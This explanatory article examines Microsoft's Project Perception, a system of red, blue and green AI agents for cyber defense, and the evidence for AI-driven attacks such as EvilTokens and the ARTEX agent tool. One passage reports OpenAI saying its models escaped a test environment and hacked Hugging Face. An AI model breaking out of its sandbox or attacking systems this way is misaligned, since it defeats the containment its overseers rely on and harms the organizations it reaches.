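# Microsoft's Project Perception: AI agents for cyber defense

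## What is Project Perception?

Project Perception is a Microsoft security system in which teams of AI agents look for weaknesses in an organization's systems, investigate signs of attack, and fix problems or propose fixes. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan steps and operate tools until it reaches a goal. Perception has red agents that look for ways in, blue agents that detect and investigate attacks, and green agents that repair and harden systems. The agents run inside Microsoft Defender, the company's threat-protection product, where people set their limits and approve the most consequential actions.

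Hayete Gallot, the head of Microsoft Security, announced Project Perception on 27 July 2026 at an event in San Francisco and in a Microsoft post, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*. Gallot had returned to Microsoft from Google in February, and *Microsoft's Latest Security Play* (Foley, 2026) described Perception as the first major security product under Gallot. A preview, or trial release, opened on 3 August. Microsoft called the preview public, but CRN's *Microsoft's Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools* called it private.

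On 17 November, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2026) renamed the system Microsoft Perception and made it generally available, meaning that customers can buy it as a finished product. Some parts remained in preview. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four blue agents and the Recon Agent as released, but not the integrations or a function for shielding vulnerabilities. Most earlier writing about the system uses the old name, including Microsoft's *Introducing the Project Perception Community* (2026), from 4 November.

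### How a security team handles an alert by hand

Most of the work Microsoft wants to give these agents belongs to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems and responds to attacks. In a common case, an employee types a password into a fake login page, and a criminal uses it to sign in that evening.

Software on laptops, mail servers and login systems records events such as sign-ins and program launches. Security products run detection rules over those records. For example, a rule might match when an employee signs in from a country where they have never worked. The product then raises an alert, a notice that something may be an attack, and adds it to a queue of other alerts.

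Some time later an analyst opens the alert and starts triage, which means deciding whether it is real and how soon it needs attention. The analyst checks routine things, such as whether the employee is travelling or whether the company's own remote-access service routes traffic through that country. Many alerts have an innocent explanation, and the analyst closes them and moves on.

This one has no innocent explanation, so the analyst investigates what the intruder did with the account. They check which messages the intruder read, whether the intruder set up a rule to forward mail to themselves, and whether they reached any other machine. The answers are often spread across several products, each with its own search screen, so the analyst copies account names and timestamps from one to the next to build a timeline. During the investigation, someone locks the account and may also disconnect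 a laptop from the network.

That stops the intruder but leaves the weakness in place. A lasting fix, such as a stricter login check or a software update, is usually another team's job, so the SOC requests it by filing a ticket in a tracking system. The other team has its own backlog, and it may want to test the change and then wait for a night when it can restart the servers.

Much of the delay in cyber defense comes from alerts waiting for an analyst, and much of the rest comes from repetitive work. In its November announcement, Microsoft said that defense still too often proceeds one alert, one investigation and one response at a time, so the length of the queue and the number of analysts limit how much a team can examine. Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, a newsletter for people who use these products, described analysts clicking through "the same five investigation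 steps". Teams also lose time when they hand findings over for repair, and sometimes the handover never happens. Scott Woodgate, a general manager at Microsoft Security, told CRN that some of the outside firms that run security operations for customers had not yet turned what they learned there into fixes.

United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026) calls the whole sequence "detect-investigate-ticket-remediate" and adds a shortage of skilled staff to the list of strains. All of these descriptions come from a vendor and commentators, and none is based on measurements of how staff spend their time. They are consistent with each other, though, and explain why Microsoft built a system that covers the repair as well as the alert.

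### Vulnerabilities, patches and the team colors

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a system's owner never meant to allow. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes one that came from a small mistake in a Windows service that negotiates encryption keys for private network connections. While handling incoming data, the service copied a record. The copy contained the address of a 16-byte block of memory but not the block itself, so two parts of the program each released the same block when finished. Releasing memory twice corrupts the program's tracking of which memory is in use, and attackers have well-understood ways to use that corruption to take control. On a machine with the right configuration, an attacker could trigger the flaw with two network packets and no password. The service runs with some of the highest privileges in Windows.

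A patch is a software change that removes such a flaw. Microsoft patched this one in April 2026 as part of Patch Tuesday, its monthly release of security fixes. Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes every vulnerability as a race between a defender and an attacker to find it first. Once a patch is out, customers are in a second race, to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. The patch protects only the machines that have installed it, and its publication gives attackers a hint about where to look.

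There are many such races. Microsoft (2026) reported roughly 40,000 newly catalogued vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. No organization runs all the affected software, but a large one runs enough of it that it has to decide what to fix first. Some weaknesses have no patch, such as an old account that still has administrator rights or a file store left open to the internet. Defenders fix these by changing settings, which security people call hardening.

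Organizations have long used red and blue teams to find weaknesses before criminals do. A red team attacks its own organization, or a client's, with permission and under agreed rules. It might send fake login pages to staff, try the passwords it collects, and then move from machine to machine to see whether it can reach the payroll system. The blue team defends the organization by watching for intruders, investigating alerts and writing new detection rules, so a SOC does blue-team work. Afterwards the two teams compare notes, and the most useful part is usually the list of red-team actions that nobody noticed. Skilled attackers are expensive to hire, so these exercises tend to be occasional, and each report describes the network as it was that month.

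As Foley pointed out, Microsoft did not invent the colors. Green has a less settled meaning than red or blue, and in Perception it stands for remediation. Microsoft adds the claim that software can play all three roles continuously, with red agents passing their findings to blue agents to judge and then to green agents to repair.

### An assistant that answers and an agent that acts

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. Engineers make an agent by putting the model inside a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as a search over sign-in records and a command that locks an account. The model names a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or the program stops it. In the case of the stolen password, an agent could look up the sign-in,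 notice that it came from an unfamiliar country, search the mailbox for new forwarding rules and reach a verdict before any analyst opened the alert.

An assistant can use the same model, but a person asks each question, reads the answer, and decides what to do next.

Microsoft sells Project Perception alongside Security Copilot, a chat interface for security staff that it introduced three years earlier. Its product page calls Security Copilot "AI that assists" and Perception "AI that acts", and describes them as complementary products with separate prices. According to Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*, the launch demonstrations dealt only with hardening web applications. Blue agents evaluated a piece of threat intelligence and passed it to red agents, which scanned for vulnerabilities and worked out paths an attacker could take. Green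 agents then wrote a possible fix and submitted it as a pull request on GitHub, the code-hosting service, for a developer to accept or reject.

The two products overlap more than their slogans suggest. In August, Microsoft's *Unified AI Defense* (2026) tried to sort out the company's overlapping security tools. Its summary describes Security Copilot as an "extensible agent platform" as well as an assistant, while Perception accepts requests in a chat window. Microsoft is also inconsistent about how far the green agents go. Near the top of the product page they "remediate and harden", but in the questions and answers further down they prioritize risks and "recommend actions". The difference matters because a recommendation leaves the vulnerability open until someone follows it.

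Microsoft has also changed its marketing copy for *Project Perception*. During the preview, the page included the line "You set the strategy; the agents carry the load." In the November version, customers set guardrails and approve high-impact actions. The later wording is closer to Trent's paraphrase of the pitch, "we'll work the alert, and check with you before we act," though marketing copy is weak evidence.

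### Perception, MDASH and MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Microsoft promoted three new names together in July, and press reports have been mixing them up since. The table compares them with Security Copilot.

| Name | What it is | What it works on | Announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security Copilot | Chat assistant | Questions from security staff | 2023 |
| Perception | System of red, blue and green agents | An organization's devices, accounts, alerts and settings | 27 July 2026 |
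| MDASH | System of more than 100 agents for software flaws | Source code | 12 May 2026 |
| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | AI model | Text that MDASH passes to it | 27 July 2026 |

MDASH is a codename, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. Several members of the Microsoft team behind it came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated bug-finding run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. MDASH analyzes source code in stages. It first indexes the code and maps the places an attacker could reach. Auditor agents examine those places and write up suspected flaws with their evidence. A second group of agents, the debaters, then argues for and against each suspected flaw, and a finding gains credibility if they fail to refute it. After merging duplicates, the system tries to build an input that triggers the flaw, and runs it.

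MDASH found the double release of memory described earlier. The bug spanned six source files, and Microsoft says the strongest evidence for it was another spot in the same code where a programmer had handled the copy correctly. MDASH needs source code for this, so it matters most to organizations that write software, while Perception is for anyone with computers to defend.

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is one of the models that MDASH's agents use. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists 137 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which only about 5 billion are active at a time, which makes the model cheap to run. Microsoft made it by training a coding model further on security work. Only customers Microsoft has approved can use it, and only inside MDASH. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, wrote that the model can handle up to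 90% of MDASH's tasks, while the hardest go to GPT-5.4, a larger model from OpenAI. David Weston, who runs AI security at Microsoft, told Axios the figure was roughly 95% (*Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*, 2026).

Perception entered public preview the week after that Axios report, while the model was in private preview. The report instead says the model would enter public preview that week. According to United Nations University, all of Perception's agents run on MDASH and the model. Foley describes MDASH as the harness that will coordinate those agents.

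The reporters' mistake is understandable, because Microsoft uses the word "harness" for both MDASH and the separate layer of Perception that assigns work to agents. Suleyman and Gallot also described Perception as supplying agents for security workflows "in MDASH", which reverses the relationship. Elsewhere in the same post, they said that MDASH scans code and the results feed Perception. At launch the model had no role in Perception's other work, but they said it soon would. By November, Microsoft's product page listed the MAI-Cyber family among Perception's models.

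TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) distinguishes between the three and explains why the difference matters to buyers. In July, Microsoft's two headline numbers were a score of about 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, and a cost saving of almost half. Both are results for MDASH running with the new model. Neither measures how well Perception's agents triage an alert or repair a customer's network, or what that work costs.

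## Why does Microsoft say defenders need AI agents?

In Microsoft's launch post for Perception, Gallot wrote that "the cost of offense is falling" and that attackers can generate exploits (code or data that takes advantage of a vulnerability) faster and run larger campaigns. Gallot added that defenses built for human opponents cannot keep pace. At the launch event, Weston said, "We believe fundamentally you need agents to fight agents," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

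Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Attacks are becoming cheaper, faster and more automated.
2. Defense at human pace cannot keep up with such attacks.
3. Only AI agents can match AI agents.
4. Defenders therefore need a system like Perception.

Gallot's post gave no attack figures to support any of these steps. On stage, Gallot went further, saying the world had moved past attacks that merely use AI, to "autonomous AI attacking customers". There was little public evidence for that in July. CyberScoop's *Microsoft debuts AI cybersecurity offerings as competition heats up* noted that the direst warnings about AI in attackers' hands had "yet to come to fruition". Cybersecurity Dive, which reported Gallot's remark, pointed to a case in May in which Google's threat researchers found hackers using AI to build a working exploit for a flaw the software's developer did not know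 about. The hackers planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google warned the developer in time.

An autonomous AI agent has also reportedly compromised production infrastructure, the live systems an organization depends on, according to *Microsoft deploys agentic security system to combat AI-powered attacks* (Tredger, 2026). It was reportedly one of the first such cases disclosed, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, responded by urging organizations to review their defenses. Tredger named neither the victim nor the agent. CyberScoop reported that, in the week before Microsoft's launch, OpenAI said its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a major platform for AI code. The two reports may describe the same event. If they do, the case shows that an agent could break into a real company's systems, but it is weak evidence of a rise in AI-powered crime,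 since no criminal sent the agent.

Better evidence came in the autumn, from a phishing service called EvilTokens and a hacking tool called ARTEX.

### EvilTokens and the 85-minute attack

EvilTokens rented out the tools criminals needed to take over Microsoft 365 email accounts. Its customers tricked people into approving a sign-in on a genuine Microsoft page, which gave them access without the password. The usual second login check did not help because the victim approved the request. According to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), the service cost $1,500 to start and $500 a month after that. The price included 44 ready-made email themes and an AI assistant that read a stolen mailbox to identify who in the company could move money.

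The EvilTokens service first appeared in February. Microsoft says it compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at 10,000 organizations, a count that Ticong's *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (2026) also reports. On 22 September, Microsoft announced in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) that it and its partners had disrupted the operation.

The EvilTokens service is decent support for the claim that attacks are getting cheaper. Daily Security Review's *EvilTokens Service Breaches 340 Microsoft 365 Orgs via OAuth Tokens* traces its method to Russian state-linked groups, which used it against selected government and corporate accounts. Criminals who could never have developed the method themselves can now rent it for $500 a month. That price alone doesn't show a fall, since nobody has published what the same attack cost before.

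Microsoft also uses EvilTokens to show how much faster attacks have become. It says activity that took about 14 days a year ago took 85 minutes in comparable recent attacks, while the number of targeted users grew from 10 to 3,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean the recent attacks were about 240 times as fast and targeted 300 times as many users.

I would not take it at face value, and neither should a buyer.

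The comparison does not specify when the timing of each attack starts. In an earlier account of a campaign that used the same method, Microsoft said the attackers typically checked which email addresses were live 10 to 15 days before they sent any phishing messages. Even a very modern attack will appear to take about two weeks if timing starts with that check, but only minutes if it starts when the victim clicks.

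The comparison also does not control for differences between the attackers or their targets. Someone going after 10 chosen people may work slowly to avoid notice, while someone emailing 3,000 has little reason to. The comparison does not separate the effect of AI from that of buying a finished kit, whose stock emails and ready-made hosting would save days even without AI. The 3,000 figure counts the people targeted, so it does not show how many fell for the attack. Attacks have plausibly become faster, but the ratio is useless for measuring how much faster they have become in general.

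*Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reported a broader version of the claim in October, when Microsoft warned that AI had given attackers the advantage. That warning concerns yet another interval, the time attackers need once they are inside.

### ARTEX

In July, the month Microsoft announced Perception, a developer released ARTEX, a free tool intended for authorized security testing. A person types in an objective, and a team of AI agents pursues it. Criminals and state-backed hackers soon began using it. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* summarizes a warning that the FBI issued on 13 November. The FBI said the attacks had been happening since at least August, with victims in finance, government, energy, healthcare and several other sectors. In some intrusions, the attackers gained administrator-level access less than three hours after choosing a target.

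Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) provides the best evidence on automation, because the security company's researchers could see into the attackers' control consoles. They found that attackers set an initial goal and left the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. They also identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public internet at the time. These figures count installations, some of which may belong to legitimate testers, and a single installation can attack many victims.

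The known harm is more uneven than the installation count suggests. The FBI says attackers stole personal data on roughly 67,000 people in a campaign against South Korean financial organizations. Microsoft linked ARTEX to a break-in at the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup that gave a Chinese state-aligned group access to the Microsoft 365 environments of more than 2,250 customers. Todd's article does not say how many of those customers, if any, lost anything. Amazon's evidence came from decoy servers it runs to attract attackers, and Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* cautions that details of any harm to real victims are limited.

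Even so, Gallot's remark about autonomous attacks looks much better supported in December than it did in July. Google Cloud's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written by a competitor's researchers, calls these attacks "machine-speed intrusions" and a new paradigm. The attacks are probably cheap too, since ARTEX was free and the FBI says attackers mostly ran it on low-cost models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. We don't yet know what share of all attacks they make up. Microsoft's annual Digital Defense Report will not show this yet, because it covers July 2025 to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026) and ARTEX appeared just after that period.

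### More than 1,000 fixes in one month

At Ignite in November, Microsoft executives offered another sign of danger, saying that month's Patch Tuesday had fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 100 in March. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reports these figures, citing the trade publication Dark Reading.

Most of the tenfold rise over eight months probably comes from better searching rather than worse code, and Microsoft did much of that searching itself. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Tests Mythos to Identify and Mitigate Vulnerabilities* reported on Microsoft's trials of Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April for defensive work. MDASH followed in May. The vulnerabilities that Microsoft finds and fixes already existed, so customers who install the patches are safer than they were in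 March.

Attackers can also use AI to search for flaws, as the exploit Google found in May shows, and they quickly use what others publish. Microsoft has reported that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk to fewer than ten days. It also noted that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added more than 110 entries to its list of exploited vulnerabilities between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure.

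The 110 flaws known to have been exploited are well under 1% of the roughly 40,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in the first half of 2026. Even allowing for slightly different periods and unnoticed attacks, attackers use very few of the flaws that researchers find. The total number of flaws fixed on a Patch Tuesday is therefore a poor measure of danger. A better measure would be the number that attackers exploited before a patch existed, which the headline total doesn't separate from the rest.

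The total number of fixes is still a fair measure of work. A team has to decide which of 1,000 fixes to install tonight and which can wait for testing, and one that handled 100 a month will not handle ten times as many by trying harder. The extra work supports Microsoft's argument better than the suggestion that software has become ten times as dangerous.

### How much of defense happens at human pace?

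Given the ARTEX timings, an alert that waits three hours in a queue may reach an analyst after the attacker has taken over an administrator's account. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, suggested to Todd that organizations check how long they take to approve disabling a compromised application, and compare that with the three hours. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, another security vendor, warned that an attack this short "will not wait for a ticket queue".

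Older kinds of attack were already straining the same process. Microsoft described a ransomware group, Storm-1175, that locked up victims' files as little as 24 hours after breaking in through a web-facing system. An attack that starts on a Friday evening can finish before the people who approve changes are back at work.

But a lot of defense happens before the attack, when speed matters much less. The FBI found that ARTEX produces large amounts of conspicuous traffic, which may set off alarms. In the intrusions it described, security software on the victims' machines blocked the agents' attempts to reach the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts across a Windows network. Somebody had installed that software at human speed, probably long before the attacks.

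The claim that people are too slow holds for decisions that someone must make during an attack, such as whether to cut off an account that might belong to a legitimate supplier. But acting too quickly can destroy evidence, which is why the FBI advised victims of the ConnectWise break-in not to delete the affected applications as a first response. Perception also needs human approval before its most consequential actions, so a person can still be the slowest part of the response.

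### "You need agents to fight agents"

Weston presented this claim as a belief, and it is the hardest part of the argument to test. In *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*, Montenegro (2026) found it hard to dispute the milder claim that defenders cannot counter coordinated swarms of agents with assistants that handle one task at a time. Montenegro is an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that also does work for technology companies.

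The milder version leaves out a third option, ordinary automation. A fixed rule can lock an account within seconds of a suspicious sign-in without an AI model's reasoning. The software that protected the domain controllers did not need to be an agent. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit and its partners took down EvilTokens' infrastructure in a disruption campaign that bore little resemblance to a fight between automated attackers and defenders.

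Rules work poorly in unfamiliar situations. A rule that locks accounts after every odd sign-in will lock out travelling employees, and staff will soon demand that someone turn it off. An agent could instead judge each sign-in and, if it finds an intruder, trace what they accessed. If agents have an advantage over other defenses, it is probably in this investigation between the alarm and the fix. To demonstrate this advantage, Microsoft would have to compare how agents and well-tuned ordinary automation perform against the same attacks.

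Weston gave Axios a more modest and better argument than the slogan: "We're not going to let the attackers have all the productivity increase." This argument holds even if agents aren't the only possible defense. If AI reduces the skilled labor needed for hacking, defenders whose investigations still take as much skilled labor as before will fall behind, whatever other protections they have.

Both versions of the argument would support a rival product equally well. United Nations University found the reasoning persuasive but still listed Perception's performance in production among the things Microsoft had yet to prove. In late November, Pulapaka (2026) connected the argument to Perception more directly in *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception*, promising to show how Perception turns a single article about a threat into checks for exposure, new detections and a prioritized list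 of fixes. That would help a team reading about ARTEX for the first time, but catching ARTEX's agents during a three-hour intrusion is harder.

### Deceived people, stolen passwords and basic hygiene

Montenegro asked Microsoft an awkward question about the launch demonstration, which dealt with flaws in a web application. Many real intrusions begin instead with an attacker deceiving a person, such as by phoning the help desk while pretending to be an employee or talking someone into reading out a login code. In these cases, there is no faulty code to fix.

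Attacks in the following months support this concern. EvilTokens depended on deceiving people. In October, Palmer (2026) reported in *Widespread Token-Spraying Attacks Target Microsoft 365 Accounts* on another campaign against Microsoft 365 email, which relied on phishing, social engineering and stolen session tokens, the digital passes that keep a user signed in. Even ARTEX fits this pattern, and Haber described it as "logging in with keys it finds lying around". Before the ConnectWise break-in, the same group tried to guess its way into 327 accounts at eight organizations, but Microsoft logged more than 151,000 failed sign-ins and no successful ones. The group got in with stolen credentials belonging to applications that customers had already approved.

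Microsoft replied to Montenegro that application security and the SOC's work are converging because flaws are now easier to find, and that the same agents can pursue stolen credentials. Montenegro called this reasonable but remained wary that real environments are messier than the demonstration. Microsoft's reply is strongest for what happens after credentials are stolen. An agent that monitors sign-ins could detect a supplier's application connecting from an unfamiliar place, even at night when no one is on watch. It can do little to protect an employee from being deceived over the phone.

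A related objection is that basic security hygiene may stop fast attacks as well as slow ones. The FBI's list of ARTEX's ways in includes long-familiar weaknesses such as weak administrator passwords and web services that don't require a login. According to Daily Security Review, Microsoft's own advice against the EvilTokens method was to switch off the sign-in option it abuses for anyone who doesn't need it. An organization can do that in an afternoon, and the change works equally well whether an attack takes 14 days or 85 minutes.

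This advice is well known, but many organizations still do not follow it. They forget about an old supplier portal, or the person who ran it leaves. Hogue-Spears wants every internet-facing system to have a named owner and regular security tests. This is sensible but a lot of work for a company with hundreds of such systems, and agents that search continuously for weaknesses could do some of it. In a spring post quoted by PYMNTS, Microsoft recommended keeping up with patches, reducing exposure and using AI-powered security products. The first two are basic security practices, and a buyer who has neglected them would do well to start there, since they usually cost less than a new system and do not depend on how well its agents perform.

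### Microsoft as a witness

Microsoft sells AI agents for cyber defense and also supplies much of the evidence for the threat they are meant to counter. It counted the EvilTokens victims, made the 85-minute comparison, published the Patch Tuesday totals and traced the ConnectWise attack. It has an obvious interest in alarming its customers, including the smaller African organizations that its regional security adviser told Tredger had become attractive targets.

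In Microsoft's defense, only it could have gathered some of this evidence, because it runs the sign-in systems that the attackers abused and can count failed logins across several victims. Outsiders have also confirmed important parts of Microsoft's account. On CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 5.20.26* (2026), Jamie Levy of the security company Huntress described EvilTokens incidents at 344 organizations within 16 days, which is more than 20 a day at a company that sees only a small part of the market. Microsoft's total of 10,000 organizations since February is fewer than 50 a day worldwide, so it does not look inflated.

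The evidence on ARTEX comes from the widest range of sources. Check Point, Google, Amazon and CrowdStrike all reported on it separately. They also sell security products, so they all benefit from a frightening threat, but they have no reason to help Microsoft in particular. The FBI has nothing to sell, although its alert draws partly on Microsoft's findings. The 85-minute figure has no comparable support, and it would be easier to believe if Microsoft published when each measurement started and stopped.

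## How does the system turn security data into action?

In its launch post, Microsoft described Perception as a "cyber stack" of six layers. Records of activity go in at the bottom, and changes to accounts, devices and settings come out at the top.

| Layer | What enters | What happens | What leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signals and sensors | Activity on devices, accounts, email and cloud services | Software records it | Event records and alerts |
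| Security context | Event records, alerts and threat intelligence | Software links them into a map of the organization | The part of the map that bears on a task |
| Models | A task and its context | A model works out an answer or a next step | Text, including requests to use a tool |
| Harness | A playbook, a typed request or a trigger | Software assigns the work and enforces limits | Assignments and a session record |
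| Agents | An assignment, context and tools | An agent investigates, tests or plans | A finding, a recommendation or a decision |
| Actuators | A decision | A security product carries it out | A changed account, device or setting |

A real task moves back and forth between these layers. An agent calls a model at every step, often goes back for more context, and may hand its finding to another agent before the system makes any change. Microsoft has published much more about the purpose of each layer than about its engineering, so some of what follows describes how such systems generally work.

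### Signals and sensors

A sensor is software that records what happens in one part of an organization's systems. Defender for Endpoint, which runs on laptops and servers, records events such as program launches and network connections. Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, records who signed in and from where. Azure Resource Manager, which customers use to create and change resources in Microsoft's cloud, provides data on which resources exist. Microsoft Sentinel collects logs from many products, including other companies' products.

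Some of Perception's inputs already contain conclusions drawn by other software or people, and any mistakes in those conclusions carry over into Perception. In Microsoft's launch diagram, these inputs include threat intelligence, a service that tracks weaknesses, and a behavior-analytics service that compares what a person or machine is doing with what is normal for them.

The records also arrive in different formats. One product may identify an employee by email address, another by a short login name and a third by a long number. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) introduced a function, still in preview, that converts records to a standard format as they arrive, so analysts and agents don't have to handle the differences in every search. Microsoft also began previewing built-in storage that keeps Defender data for 90 days. A team investigating an intruder who got in four months ago would need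 older records from another source.

### Security context: from events to a graph

Microsoft describes the context layer as a continuously updated representation of an organization's assets, identities, relationships, risks and activities. Much of it takes the form of graphs, in which points represent things such as accounts and servers, and lines between them represent relationships such as "can sign in to".

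Microsoft has not published its procedure for building these graphs, but software that does this job generally has to:

1. Match names, so that the email address, the login name and the long number all lead to one employee.
2. Turn repeated events into relationships. If the employee signs in to the same server 500 times, the graph needs only one line between them, perhaps with the date of the latest sign-in.
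3. Attach facts to the points, for example that a server has an unpatched flaw or that a database holds salaries.
4. Add new relationships as they appear and delete those that no longer hold.

The deletions are easy to get wrong. A system usually records when an administrator grants a permission, but there may be no record when somebody permanently unplugs an old server.

An earlier Microsoft Defender feature suggests how the second step might work. It groups and sequences raw events into standardized descriptions of "who did what to whom". It also labels them using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

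Microsoft's launch diagram names eleven kinds of context. Going by the usual meanings of the terms, an identity graph links people, accounts and permissions, while an exposure graph links weaknesses to the machines and data they endanger. An attack graph combines such links into routes an intruder could take. The diagram also lists lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to the next. A process tree records which program started which, so an investigator can trace a suspicious command back to an email attachment, for example. A few of the eleven, such as "alert triage" and "red team operations", sound more like tasks than maps, and Microsoft's post doesn't explain what they contain.

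### An invented example

The following graph is a made-up example. A criminal has stolen the password of Maria, a salesperson at a company with a file server, a reporting server and a payroll database.

- Maria's account can sign in to the file server.
- The file server holds a saved administrator password for the reporting server.
- The reporting server can read the payroll database.

Each of these facts could come from a different product. Entra ID might supply Maria's access rights, Defender for Endpoint the saved password, and Azure Resource Manager the connection to the database. Nobody looking at only one product would see that a salesperson's password could be used to reach everyone's salary data. The graph also makes a simple fix easy to find, since deleting the saved password breaks the route.

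Microsoft calls this form of context "token-efficient". Models process text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and more tokens cost more and usually take longer to process. The three lines above contain fewer than 50 tokens. If Maria's account and the three machines had produced 70,000 log records in the past two weeks, at about 100 tokens each, reading them all would take 7 million tokens.

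That comparison overstates the graph's advantage, because no sensible engineer would give a model every record. The agent would search the logs, and a good set of searches might return 100 records, or 10,000 tokens, which is still about 200 times as many tokens as the graph needs. The agent would also have to know what to look for. It would first find the machines Maria can use, then check each one for saved passwords, and then find out what those passwords open. If Maria can sign in to 40 machines instead of one, the number of searches grows quickly, and so does the chance that the model misses a step or makes one up. With a graph, ordinary software has already matched up the records and can find the route without a model.

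Software still has to build the graph and keep it current all day, whether or not any agent needs it. Most of the saving should come from many agents sharing the result. Microsoft says this reduces time, computing and cost, but its launch post gives no token counts with and without the graph, so the size of the saving is unknown.

A graph of access rights also can't answer every question. In the example, an agent could learn from the graph that the thief was able to reach the payroll database, but not whether the thief did. To find that out, the agent would need records of sign-ins and database queries. Microsoft says Perception's Attack Investigation Agent examines relevant activity, including activity that raised no alert. In Intune, Microsoft's product for managing devices, Perception answers questions by writing and running queries across several data sources. The agents therefore still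 read a good deal of ordinary data after consulting the graph. The token savings are probably largest for routine questions and smallest for long investigations.

### What if the map is wrong?

theCUBE Research's *Microsoft Just Described What AI-Native Cybersecurity Looks Like* argues that shared context matters more than the agents themselves. It also points out the danger in depending on it. A security agent with stale or fragmented context could approve access it should have blocked, or miss an intruder who is already moving between machines.

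Montenegro raises the related problem of coverage. The likely gaps are software that staff use without telling the IT department, accounts that nobody manages, and out-of-date inventories, and real intrusions tend to start in these places. If someone at Maria's company had copied the payroll data to a forgotten test server, the graph would not include that server, so the agents could reason correctly and still report that the data was safe. Microsoft says that shared context makes the agents' reasoning more accurate and consistent. This is plausible, but an error in the graph could also mislead every agent that relies on it.

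The age of the data also matters. In July, Microsoft described the agents' understanding as "near real-time". In November, it wrote that improvements to Intune were moving device data "closer to near real time", which suggests that some of it had been arriving more slowly. In Intune, Perception's answers include timestamps that show how current the data is, and Perception flags partial results.

A buyer can test this layer without any knowledge of AI. They can set up a new server, remove an employee's access to an old one, and measure how long Perception's answers take to reflect both changes.

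### Matching a task to a model

Perception uses several models. Microsoft says the system picks the right one for each task based on quality, reliability, cost and latency (the time it takes to get an answer).

These criteria often conflict. An agent that triages thousands of routine phishing reports needs a fast, cheap model, because a small cost per report adds up. An agent piecing together a week-long intrusion can wait several minutes for a larger model to produce a better answer. For a task that ends in locking accounts, a slightly less capable model that behaves consistently may be the better choice.

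The clearest published example is how MDASH divides work between MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4, which gets the hardest tasks. MDASH could identify those tasks beforehand, or it could try the cheaper MAI-Cyber-1-Flash first and switch to GPT-5.4 if that fails.

Trying the cheap model first suits MDASH, where a test input either triggers the suspected flaw or doesn't, so failure is often easy to detect. Triage has no such test. If a small model wrongly concludes that the sign-in to Maria's account was innocent, its verdict looks the same as a correct one, and nothing prompts a second attempt with a larger model. The MDASH example therefore illustrates the principle well but is little evidence of how well it works for alerts.

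Microsoft has not published Perception's routing rules. The company says in its launch post that the system "continuously selects" the best capabilities for a task, which sounds as if the software chooses as it runs. It also says its researchers test models on real security workflows to match each task with a model, which sounds more as if people assign the models in advance. Perception may well use both methods. Forrester compared the arrangement to a multiplexer, an electronic switch that connects one of several inputs to a single output, and recommends that anyone building a harness support several models in this way.

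Microsoft's current product page lists quality, speed and cost, but no longer reliability. Reliability is the criterion a SOC would least want to lose, but one missing word on a marketing page is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Microsoft says the multi-model design lets customers benefit from advances in AI without being tied to one model. But an agent's behavior may change when Microsoft replaces the model behind it, so even a customer's thorough tests of the agent may no longer be valid.

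### The harness, the orchestrator and the message bus

Someone can start work by choosing a playbook or describing a goal in chat. They can also set a trigger that runs a playbook automatically, for instance to begin triage before an analyst opens the alert. The harness then assigns the work, controls which tools each agent may use, and keeps a record called the session. According to United Nations University, the session contains the agents' activity and recommendations, and people's approvals and interventions.

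According to Montenegro, an orchestrator agent routes work to the other agents, and a message bus passes context between them. In its launch post, Microsoft mentions neither component and describes only a harness that coordinates models and agents. Montenegro questioned Microsoft directly, so the description is probably accurate, though brief.

A message bus is a shared channel on which programs post messages for other programs to pick up. The sender doesn't need to know who will use the message. In Maria's case, the exchange might go like this:

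1. A blue agent concludes that someone has stolen Maria's password and posts the finding.
2. The orchestrator assigns a red agent to work out what the thief could reach. The red agent uses the graph and posts the route to the payroll database.
3. A green agent picks up the route and proposes deleting the saved password on the file server.

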